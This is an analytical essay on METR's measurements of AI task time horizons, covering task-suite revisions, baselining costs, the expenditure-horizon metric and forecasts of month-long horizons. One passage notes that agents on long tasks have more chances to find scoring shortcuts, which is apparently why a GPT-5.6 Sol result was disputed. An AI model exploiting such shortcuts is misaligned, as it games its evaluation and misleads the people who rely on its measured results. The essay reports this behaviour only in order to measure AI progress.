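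METR notes that the new horizons generally lie inside the old 95% intervals. Among the seven models above, the only exception is the November version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, also lies inside the old interval, but it is less than two days above the lower end of 129.

As METR points out, this agreement means less than it seems to, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. But 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, 102 of them unchanged, so much of the random error from the choice of tasks is the same in both estimates. Zhao also found that the two releases share 1,707 agent runs, and warns that the releases are not independent replications.

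A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Treat both intervals as bell curves, which gives standard deviations of about 21 days for TH1 and 14 for TH1.1. If the suites were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 25 days, and a gap of 34 days would be only 1.4 standard deviations, easily the result of chance. With shared tasks, the two estimates are correlated, by roughly

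shared tasks / √(170 × 228)

which is 0.52 for the 102 unchanged tasks and 0.79 for all 155. The same gap is then between 1.9 and 2.6 standard deviations. This ignores the family weights and the variation between runs, but it makes a real difference between the suites more likely than the overlapping intervals suggest.

The software comparison had the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.1) with one program and 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) with the other, and the intervals overlap substantially. METR's task-by-task comparison still found a significant difference, because both programs ran the same tasks and the variation between tasks cancelled out.

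### How readers took the new trend

One online commentary treated the update as confirmation that AI progress had sped up, with annual growth in horizons rising from a little over threefold to about tenfold. It based the tenfold figure on a doubling time of about three and a half months, between a four-month trend for 2024 and 2025 and a three-month trend for 2025 alone. METR's doubling time of 89 days would give 17-fold growth a year.

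The old suite already implied tenfold growth a year for models since 2024, with horizons doubling every 109 days. Ten months before the suite changed, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had also raised the possibility of an acceleration in 2024. Most of the difference between threefold and tenfold growth comes from the choice of starting year. Since 2019, horizons have doubled 1.9 times a year on either suite. Since 2024, they have doubled 3.4 times a year on the old suite and 4.1 times a year on the new one. About two-thirds of the increase from 1.9 to 4.1 comes from starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019, and one-third comes from the new suite.

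The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* instead summarised the same release as showing a similar overall trend, though it also listed the shorter doubling time since 2023. Both readings are defensible, because the long-run trend did not change and the recent one did.

Switching suites can substantially change a forecast, even over little more than a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, made when Opus 4.5 still held the record. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because it was unclear whether the recent pace was really faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Extrapolating from the TH1 horizon for Opus 4.5 at the TH1 doubling time since 2023 would give about 26 hours. The TH1.1 values would give about 45 hours,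 which is roughly 70% more and above the forecaster's 80th percentile.

Readers can also easily mistake a change of suite for a change in AI progress. After METR added Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February, akimakimov reported in *AGI Progress Journal* that METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had fallen from 165 days to 123. But the first figure comes from TH1 and the second from TH1.1. January's change of tasks and software accounts for 34 days of the drop, and February's update for only about 8. The estimate since 2019 also fell, from 196 days to 183, but the change of suite didn't cause that drop, because both suites gave the same value before the new models were added. METR's page of current figures keeps TH1 and TH1.1 as separate series, so readers can avoid this mistake.

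### No fixed rule for choosing tasks

Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, the imagined pool from which a suite is sampled. By this definition, suites from different pools measure different quantities, so their estimates can differ without either being wrong. METR similarly calls the change in trend a natural consequence of updating the tasks without "a rigid selection criteria". It considers the new suite an improvement overall and accepts a slight change in what is measured.

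METR has set out its principles for choosing tasks in its original paper, its guidelines for paid task submissions, and its work on other fields. The paper describes a collection meant to capture the skills needed for research or software engineering. That rules out many tasks, but it does not determine how many cybersecurity or optimisation problems the suite should contain at each length. Two careful teams could follow the same principles and build suites that give different doubling times. Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, had a defined pool of tasks for their workplace study, the government's catalogue of occupational tasks.

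Under a stricter rule, METR would still have had to repair faulty tasks, but readers could have told whether the 73 additions brought the suite closer to the intended pool or further from it. Without one, the difference between 165 and 131 days is a rough indication of how much the estimate can change when the same organisation revises its own tasks with the same aims. An estimate from a suite built by someone else could differ by more.

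METR could run the March 2023 GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks only because the models had not yet been withdrawn. It will have to make the same comparison with the tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, and retesting old models gets harder each time. Once the early models are gone, METR can keep them on the chart only by joining their old horizons to new ones, as it already does for everything before 2023.

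## Can the ceiling be raised by building longer tasks?

METR raised the ceiling in November 2026 by adding tasks far longer than any it had used before, and estimated the strongest models' horizons at about a working week. But METR also had to estimate how long people would take on these tasks, so the result depends more than before on whether a "40-hour" task takes a skilled person 40 hours.

Adding long tasks makes estimates more precise, at least for a while. The long tasks added in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but within about a month they were no longer enough to give a precise estimate for Opus 4.6.

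### What would it cost to time week-long tasks?

At $75 an hour, the midpoint of METR's $50 to $100 range, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs about $3,000 in wages before any bonus. Most attempts would probably fail. The curve fitted to METR's baseliners gives them a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of about 0.535, and the table extends it to longer tasks at the same hourly rate.

| Human time | Chance that a baseliner succeeds | Attempts per success | Wages per success |
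|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55% | 1.8 | $135 |
| 8 hours | 29% | 3.4 | about $2,100 |
| 40 hours | 15% | 6.8 | about $20,000 |
| 80 hours | 11% | 9.4 | about $56,000 |

These cost estimates are probably too high, because they assume that people who fail work for the full time, and many of METR's baseliners gave up early. METR also thinks the baseliners' horizon of 1.5 hours is too low. But even if half of attempts succeeded, each successful timing of a 40-hour task would cost $6,000. Ten such tasks with one timing each would cost between $60,000 and $200,000. METR had spent a little over $150,000 when it defended the small number of baselines in its original suite.

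The cost of timing people on a task also grows faster than the task's length, because longer tasks take more hours and fewer people finish them. In the table, timing a task ten times as long costs 27 times as much. If AI horizons grow tenfold in a year, METR's cost per timing at the new horizon could rise more than tenfold.

Timing one person who completes a task gives only a slightly more reliable measure of its length than an estimate by METR's staff. A clear improvement would require four successful timings, which would cost $24,000 to $80,000 per task.

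A rough calculation shows that METR can get more precision for its money by writing extra tasks and estimating their lengths than by timing each task several times. The spread in AI difficulty among tasks of the same length is a factor of 4.7, or 1.55 on the natural log scale. On that scale, the error in an estimated length is 1.05, and the error left after four timings is 0.39. Adding the squares of the spread and the error, then taking the square root, gives a total of 1.87 for an estimated task and 1.60 for one timed four times. The number of tasks needed for a given precision grows with the square of this total, so 14 estimated tasks locate a horizon about as precisely as 10 timed ones.

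That only holds for random errors. If METR's staff tend to overestimate how long week-long projects take, increasing the number of tasks from 14 to 140 won't correct the bias. Detecting it requires timing people on some of the tasks, even though this is an expensive way to reduce random error.

Other benchmarks have the same trouble with cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shocked many academics in 2024 by costing about $100,000. It argues that developers can always build harder tests, but that each one costs more than the last. Anthropic has also used a cheaper method. It asked researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. Such a survey isn't limited by the length of its longest task, but it depends on the researchers' judgement.

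### Which long tasks do models still fail?

To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, a suite needs tasks much longer than the horizon itself. With the common slope of about 0.84, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 20% of the time on tasks of about 208 hours, or just over five working weeks. If a suite's longest tasks took two weeks, that model's horizon would be estimated from its successes and a few failures, as Opus 4.6's was in TH1.1.

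Models do not always fail long tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, TH1.1 contained 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It never solved the other five, which provide much of the evidence for an upper limit on its time horizon.

The post also describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a giant game to another platform, jobs that would take one person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. The author therefore doubts that METR can measure the strongest agents' horizons by creating new software tasks similar to the old ones.

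These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because people mostly publicise the attempts that succeed. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, an agent should pass about one in six tasks that take a person 160 hours, so a few successes at that length are compatible with the estimate. The examples do suggest that very well-specified projects are easier for AI than their length implies. METR would get longer horizons if the longest tasks in its suite were projects like these than if they were projects where working out the specification is part of the work.

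Long tasks are also hard to score, as an imperfect browser shows, because the result depends more on how strict the standard is. Suppose a project has 100 independent parts and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the scoring program requires every part to be correct, the agent passes 37% of its attempts. If it allows five errors, the agent passes nearly all of them. If the project had only five parts, the agent would pass 95% of its attempts even under the strict standard. The threshold a developer sets for a month-long task therefore decides much of the outcome.

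Scoring faults also matter more with longer tasks. An agent working on a large project has more chances to find a shortcut, and each disputed result removes a larger share of the evidence because the suite has so few tasks of that length, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing projects with a clear specification and thorough tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automated scoring biases benchmarks towards this kind of clear-cut work, although he credits METR with trying to correct the bias. So the tasks that are easiest to lengthen are also the ones where human time may be the weakest guide to difficulty for AI.

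### What did METR's November 2026 update find?

The update by Kinniment and colleagues added new tasks, known as TH2, and the exponential trend continued on those that a program can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold a year.

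The 3.6-month figure is a speed-up compared with some earlier estimates but not others. Newsroom America gives four months for the original chart. METR's January estimates for recent models ranged from 2.9 to 5.4 months, depending on the suite and the starting year. The original suite had also given 3.6 months for models since 2024. The new figure is therefore better evidence that the fast pace continued than that it increased.

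A working week is well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR had declared TH1.1 unreliable. When a colleague polled METR staff, they thought AI was unlikely to reach a horizon that long in 2026.

The same figures show how much the recent trend depends on the new task lengths. Suppose the work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Astra came out seven months later. The table shows how the doubling time between the two changes if METR's estimates for the long tasks are all wrong by the same factor.

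| Error in the estimated lengths | Astra's true horizon | Doubling time since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 h | 4.0 months |
| 1.5 times too long | 27 h | 6.1 months |
| Twice too long | 20 h | 9.5 months |
| Half the true length | 80 h | 2.6 months |

METR's fit uses more models than these two, and Opus 4.6 might have a different horizon on the new suite, so the doubling time would change less. The trend since 2019 would hardly change, because a twofold error removes only one of about 16 doublings.

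For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal figures to estimate how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

If tasks in the two groups are typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, respectively (the geometric midpoints), a logistic curve through these two rates gives a rough 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The October curve has an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure for OpenAI.

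OpenAI's agents therefore improved almost as fast as the agents on METR's chart, from a level roughly one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week. Different tasks explain at least part of the gap, and OpenAI's success rates vary widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Two success rates at each date are also very little data for fitting a curve. But the comparison suggests that a suite of longer tasks can measure stronger models without bringing the measured horizon closer to their horizon on everyday research.

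### What does joining two suites assume?

Putting the new tasks on the old chart requires assuming that an estimated length on a new task means the same as a timed length on an old one, and that the relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI continues past 30 hours, the length of the longest task in TH1.1.

The first assumption could be wrong in either direction. As with the old suite's longest tasks, random errors in the estimates make the longest ratings too high on average. If METR had collected projects of all lengths and kept those that looked longest, a 40-hour estimate would correspond to a best guess of only about 15 hours, by the same calculation that reduced a 24-hour estimate to 10. If METR instead set out to write week-long projects and was as likely to make them too short as too long, the estimates would be about right on average. They could also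 be too low, since people often forget how much of a long project goes into false starts.

The second assumption is about AI models more than people. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes begins near the point where METR's suite changes from SWAA to HCAST tasks. If that change helped cause it, the change from TH1.1 to TH2 tasks could produce another flat stretch, or a steep one.

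Exam boards face a similar problem when they put two different exams on one scale. One solution is to have the same candidates take both. METR can do the same with AI models, using a model's horizon on the old tasks to predict how it will perform on the new ones.

A model with a 12-hour horizon on TH1.1 and a slope of 0.84 should pass about 27% of its attempts at 40-hour tasks. If it passes 45% of its attempts at the new tasks rated at 40 hours, those tasks are as difficult for it as 15-hour tasks in the old suite. Adding them to the chart at 40 hours would make the next generation of models look much better than the old scale would.

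A mismatch like this could have two causes. People may really need only 15 hours, in which case METR should correct the lengths. Or people may need 40 hours, but the extra length adds little difficulty for AI. The lengths would then be right, and a 40-hour horizon would fairly describe what the model can replace, but going from 12 to 40 hours would have required less progress than earlier steps of the same size. Only timing people on the new tasks can show which it is.

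Few models are useful for the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its one-hour horizon, should pass only about 2% of its attempts at 40-hour tasks. Six runs on each of 20 such tasks would yield about three passes, too few to show whether the new tasks are harder or easier than their ratings. The link between the suites therefore depends mainly on a handful of recent models, whose horizons on TH1.1 are the least certain.

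New tasks that overlap in length with the old ones would link the two sets better. If the team that wrote the week-long tasks used the same method to write tasks of 2, 8 and 20 hours, many more models would pass some and fail others. METR could then check whether tasks from the two sources are equally hard at the same rated length before relying on the new source alone.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots that check predictiveness and comparability, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include one appendix on time-horizon diagnostics and another on difficulty estimation and baselining.

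### Can METR do without a longest task?

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement on an open-ended problem. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does. The measure does not sort tasks by length. The idea came from a pattern in METR's earlier tests, in which agents did well on cheap, simple problems and fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew.

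The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers change a language model's training method to make it train as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, 82 recorded improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

METR first estimated what human progress costs. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up. METR assumed a wage of $150 an hour, or about $2,500 per 1%.

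It then let six models work on the contest independently, starting from record number 78, set in March 2026. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for the model and the computing for its experiments. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

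The measure has two advantages over a time horizon. It gives credit for partial progress, so METR doesn't have to choose a pass mark. It also counts the time contributors spent on ideas that did not work, which was most of their time, whereas METR's usual method leaves out failed baselines.

But the result depends heavily on the price of human work, which METR calls very uncertain. The next table uses the highest horizon, $3,300, and varies that price for two hypothetical agents. The first quickly makes all the progress it can and then stops, while the second's gains keep growing with the square root of its spending.

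| Human price of a 1% speed-up | Agent that stops improving | Agent that keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | $1,650 | $825 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| $5,000 | $6,600 | $13,200 |

The first agent's horizon is proportional to the price, while the second's quadruples when the price doubles. The price would double if the wage were $300 an hour, or if each 1% speed-up took 32 hours of work. Halving the cost of running the second agent would also double its expenditure horizon, even if its ideas were no better.

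It is also doubtful that each 1% took the same amount of work. At 16 hours for each 1%, the 33-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours, nearly three years of full-time work. Early gains may well have taken less time, because the training method had more obvious inefficiencies, and later gains more. If 16 hours is the average over the whole contest, the next 1% would now cost more than $2,500 in human work, and the estimated horizons of the agents, which started near the end, are too low.

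The expenditure horizon also has a ceiling, the largest budget METR will pay for. At $2,500 per 1%, people would buy a 4% speed-up for $10,000. An agent that gained more than 4% within a $10,000 limit would still be ahead of people when the money ran out, and METR could only say that its horizon was above $10,000. METR could raise the limit, but testing each agent would cost more. The contest may also run out of improvements, and very small ones are hard to detect, since 1% of a run that takes less than two minutes is about a second.

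For now, the bigger weakness is that all the estimates come from one project. METR can test how much a time horizon depends on its choice of tasks by drawing other samples from about 80 task families, but it can't do that with one contest. The agents' ideas also varied in quality. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of them could in principle become part of the project, though many were not very original.

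At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. This is close to METR's 50% horizons for the strongest models of mid-2026, but a time horizon doesn't account for how much the agent spends. The expenditure horizon means that, on one unusually well-measured project, the agent's progress with $3,300 is worth about 22 hours of a contributor's time.

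## How far can the trend be extended beyond the tasks that were measured?

METR extends one model's success curve to estimate how far that model's horizon lies beyond the tasks it mostly passes. To extend the trend, a forecaster instead fits a line to many models' horizons against their release dates and reads off when a future model will reach a given horizon. This forecast is affected by errors in each model's horizon, which are largest for the newest models, and it also assumes that progress will continue in the same way.

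Reasonable projections mostly agree to within about a year on when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month, which is only two to three and a half doublings away. They can differ by a decade or more for horizons of many years.

### The 2025 projection and what has happened since

Kwa and colleagues projected that AI models would reach a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In January 2026, METR gave the date as 2030 and said that this date and the long-run slope were among the most important numbers in the paper, more important than any single model's horizon.

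Horizons have since grown faster than a 207-day doubling time would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. Doubling every 207 days from there gives about 6 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR's November update reportedly puts Astra at about a work week. Doubling every 109 days, the pace that METR's original suite gave for models since 2024, gives about 34 hours, which is much closer. This comparison is imperfect because the 109-day fit used models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Astra's horizon depends on task lengths that METR had to estimate.

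The time left until a target is

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours and from Astra's work week, taken as 40 hours. Reaching 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings from 16 hours and 2.1 from 40 hours.

| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
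| 16 hours, spring 2026 | 24 months (spring 2028) | 15 months (summer 2027) | 12 months (spring 2027) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 14 months (November 2027) | 9 months (June 2027) | 7 months (April 2027) |

All six dates fall before the 2025 range begins, even at the old seven-month pace, because recent models are well above the old trend line.

The two starting points give the same date with a 3.6-month doubling time because growth from 16 to 40 hours in about five months is roughly that pace. But METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. If it was 25 hours, growth over those months was about half as fast.

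### Errors in level and errors in rate

If all horizons are wrong by the same factor, a projected date shifts by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of that factor. A 2.3-fold error, the typical spread between individual baseliners, is 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it shifts the date by about four months, however distant the target is. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more the further away the target is.

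| Target, starting from 16 hours | Doublings | Effect of a 2.3-fold level error | Effect of choosing 7 months over 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 4 to 5 months |
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 4 months | 12 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 4 months | 24 months |

The two effects are equal when the target is about 2.4 times the current horizon, and the pace matters more for longer targets. METR's horizons would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to move the one-month date by a year at the faster pace.

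The confidence interval around a doubling time covers only part of the uncertainty about the pace, because it is calculated for one starting year. On the TH1.1 suite, METR's interval from a straight-line fit to models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-month horizon 12 to 18 months after the 16-hour one. Starting the line in 2019 gives 22 months, and starting it in 2024 gives 10.

An error that inflates only the newest models' horizons also distorts the estimated growth rate. If METR's length estimates for its longest tasks are twice the true values, the doubling time between Opus 4.6 and Astra would rise from 4 months to 9.5, and the wait for a true one-month horizon would grow from 8 months to 29. The same twofold error in every horizon would add only about four months to the wait. Forecasters normally fit more than two models, which reduces the effect, but the effect explains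 why the lengths of a few long tasks matter so much to a forecast.

Naam found a 33-fold gap at OpenAI between the time horizon on benchmarks and the horizon on real work. That is five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's real work would trail the benchmarks by 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. If that horizon doubled only every seven months, it would take almost three years to reach the present benchmark value.

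### Which curve fits the points?

So far every projection has assumed exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tested that assumption with a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range using the data. Besides the task difficulties described earlier, it estimated a curve of ability against release date. The researcher tried four curves:

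- a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons;
- a quadratic, in which growth keeps accelerating;
- a power law, which can accelerate or slow down;
- a saturating curve, which levels off.

The researcher compared the four curves by leave-one-out prediction. This method calculates the probability that the statistical model would have given to each result after learning from all the others. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score, and a higher score means better prediction. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the curves' average squared errors were nearly identical, so the researcher treated them as fitting equally well. The exponential version's doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

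The forecasts for the 50% horizon, however, differ widely. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that associates it with an AI able to take over coding.

| Curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
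| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line date of September 2028 is more than a year later than the summer 2027 date calculated above from the same doubling time, partly because the reanalysis came before Mythos Preview. Another reason is that the reanalysis seems to use a calendar month of about 730 hours, not METR's 167. Its estimate of the 80% horizon for the last model in its data, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, was about 110 minutes on a typical task. At 4.3 months per doubling, that horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2028 and 730 hours around the end of that year. The published date for the 80% horizon, February 2029, is closer to the second of these. If the reanalysis does use a 730-hour month, its straight-line date for a 167-hour working month would be about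 nine months earlier than September 2028, around December 2027.

Leave-one-out prediction is also a weak test of a forecast. Each omitted result belongs to an AI model whose many other results already show how capable it is, so the curve over time adds little to the prediction. A more demanding test would omit every model released after some date and compare how well each curve predicts their results.

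On its page of current figures, METR reports that an exponential curve fits the horizons of models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. In linear growth, horizons gain the same number of minutes each month, and in hyperbolic growth they become infinite on a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because when such a curve is fitted only to its early part, a small change in the data can move the ceiling almost anywhere.

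A METR researcher raised the related objection that the reanalysis's alternatives would fit poorly if they also had to cover models from before 2023. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The researcher behind the reanalysis then combined the data from both suites. The four scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other, but the early models created a visible bend in the series that no single smooth curve fit well.

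The long record rules out METR's linear and hyperbolic curves but does not show that a single exponential fits the whole period. The power-law estimate did not support slowing growth. When the researcher tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, the data barely constrained that date.

The further the trend is extended, the more its shape matters. The next table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours that first doubles in 4.3 months, with each later doubling taking 10% longer or shorter than the one before. A year here means 2,000 working hours.

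| Each doubling takes | One month (3.4 doublings) | 125 years (13.9 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 16 months | about 10 years |
| the same time | 15 months | 5 years |
| 10% less than the last | 13 months | under 3 years |

The projected time until AI reaches a one-month horizon barely changes, but the time until it reaches a 125-year horizon varies by a factor of more than three. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the projected horizon becomes infinite after 43 months.

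METR's January note gives a reason to take that last case seriously: there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people at every kind of task, would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually outpace an exponential. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for this faster growth, and changing it moves the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The METR note adds that there is little data on what the parameter should be.

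### Is the pace itself changing?

The strongest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to these data, including results for unreleased models, while working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that number very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion.

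METR also listed reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

The trend in horizons follows the best model from any company, so a doubled pace at Anthropic does not mean the trend's pace has doubled. Naam says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is also no shorter than the original suite's figure for models since 2024. If the whole field had doubled its pace, the doubling time should be approaching two months.

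*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, predicted that time-horizon growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was small, but once it is a large part of the total, it can grow little faster than the total.

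Suppose the horizon grows from Astra's 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that. It would reach one month in July 2027, instead of April 2027 without the slowdown, and a working year in August 2029 instead of May 2028. Even a slowdown that soon would hardly change the forecast for month-long tasks, because the horizon is already so close to that length.

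A forecast for a related measure, the no-chain-of-thought horizon, shows how quickly a projection can go out of date. This horizon covers tasks that a model must answer directly, without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The researchers' estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturated their tasks, so here too the measurement became less certain just as the trend appeared to break.

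### What if longer tasks are unusually easy or hard?

The trend could also bend even if AI models improve at a steady pace. The relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI is known only up to 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian describe a possible case in which that relation becomes flat or steep after one day.

The table shows what happens if ability keeps rising at the rate that now produces a 3.6-month doubling time, but difficulty rises with task length at a different rate beyond 40 hours.

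| Rise in difficulty with length, beyond 40 hours | Doubling time | Time from 40 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as before | 1.8 months | 4 months |
| As before | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Twice as fast as before | 7.2 months | 15 months |

On METR's chart, the top row would look like a sharp acceleration and the bottom row like a slowdown. Either is plausible, because long projects may be easy for AI if they are very well specified and hard if they involve other people.

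Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They point out that the fitted success curves do not use release dates, so the exponential is a pattern in the results, not an assumption of the method. The method gives no reason for the pattern to continue. They warn that checks based on a straight-line relation would miss a bend that their diagnostic plots would show.

METR could test for a bend without waiting for stronger models, using the same comparison that would link the old and new suites. A model with a 40-hour horizon should pass about 23% of its attempts at 167-hour tasks, so a much higher or lower rate would reveal a bend. But the test would need month-long tasks with reliable human completion times.

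### Can other benchmarks fill the gaps?

METR does not measure every model, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. Forecasters therefore try to infer the missing horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

In February 2026, one forecaster estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR had published its own figures. The forecaster started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory to estimate how hard each benchmark is, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and how capable each model is. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks, because recent models had scores on little else, and refitted the index using ten benchmarks of difficult reasoning or agent work.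 The forecaster then fitted a straight line relating each model's capability to the logarithm of its METR horizon, using only eight models and giving the strongest twice the weight of the weakest.

The line closely matched the known horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.3-Codex, its estimate was about the same as the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's followers had guessed in a poll. For Opus 4.6, its estimate was far higher than the followers' 7.9 hours, mainly because of one excellent score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had only one benchmark in common, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher on it, 65% to 63%.

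When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks, adding it made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, look harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with an estimated time horizon of about 11 hours, and GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither of those two models' scores had changed. An index can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only from the models tested on it. When there are few, one more result can change the estimate a great deal, and with it the ranking of every model whose score depends on that benchmark.

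Companies also choose which scores to publish. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had both picked flattering ones, and personally guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to show whether the inference worked.

Later estimates use simpler rules. Naam reports that, among models METR has measured, about five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. An error of two points on the index therefore changes the inferred horizon by about 30%. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

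Todd's figure is close to the work week that Faisal reports from METR's update, but the two are not independent. Benchmark scores aren't measured in hours, so any conversion to a time horizon has to be fitted to models whose horizons have already been measured, and METR considers its TH1.1 measurements unreliable above 16 hours. For stronger models, the conversion assumes that each doubling of the horizon will continue to correspond to the same number of index points. That assumption could fail for the same reason as the trend itself, if longer tasks turn out to be easier or harder for their length.
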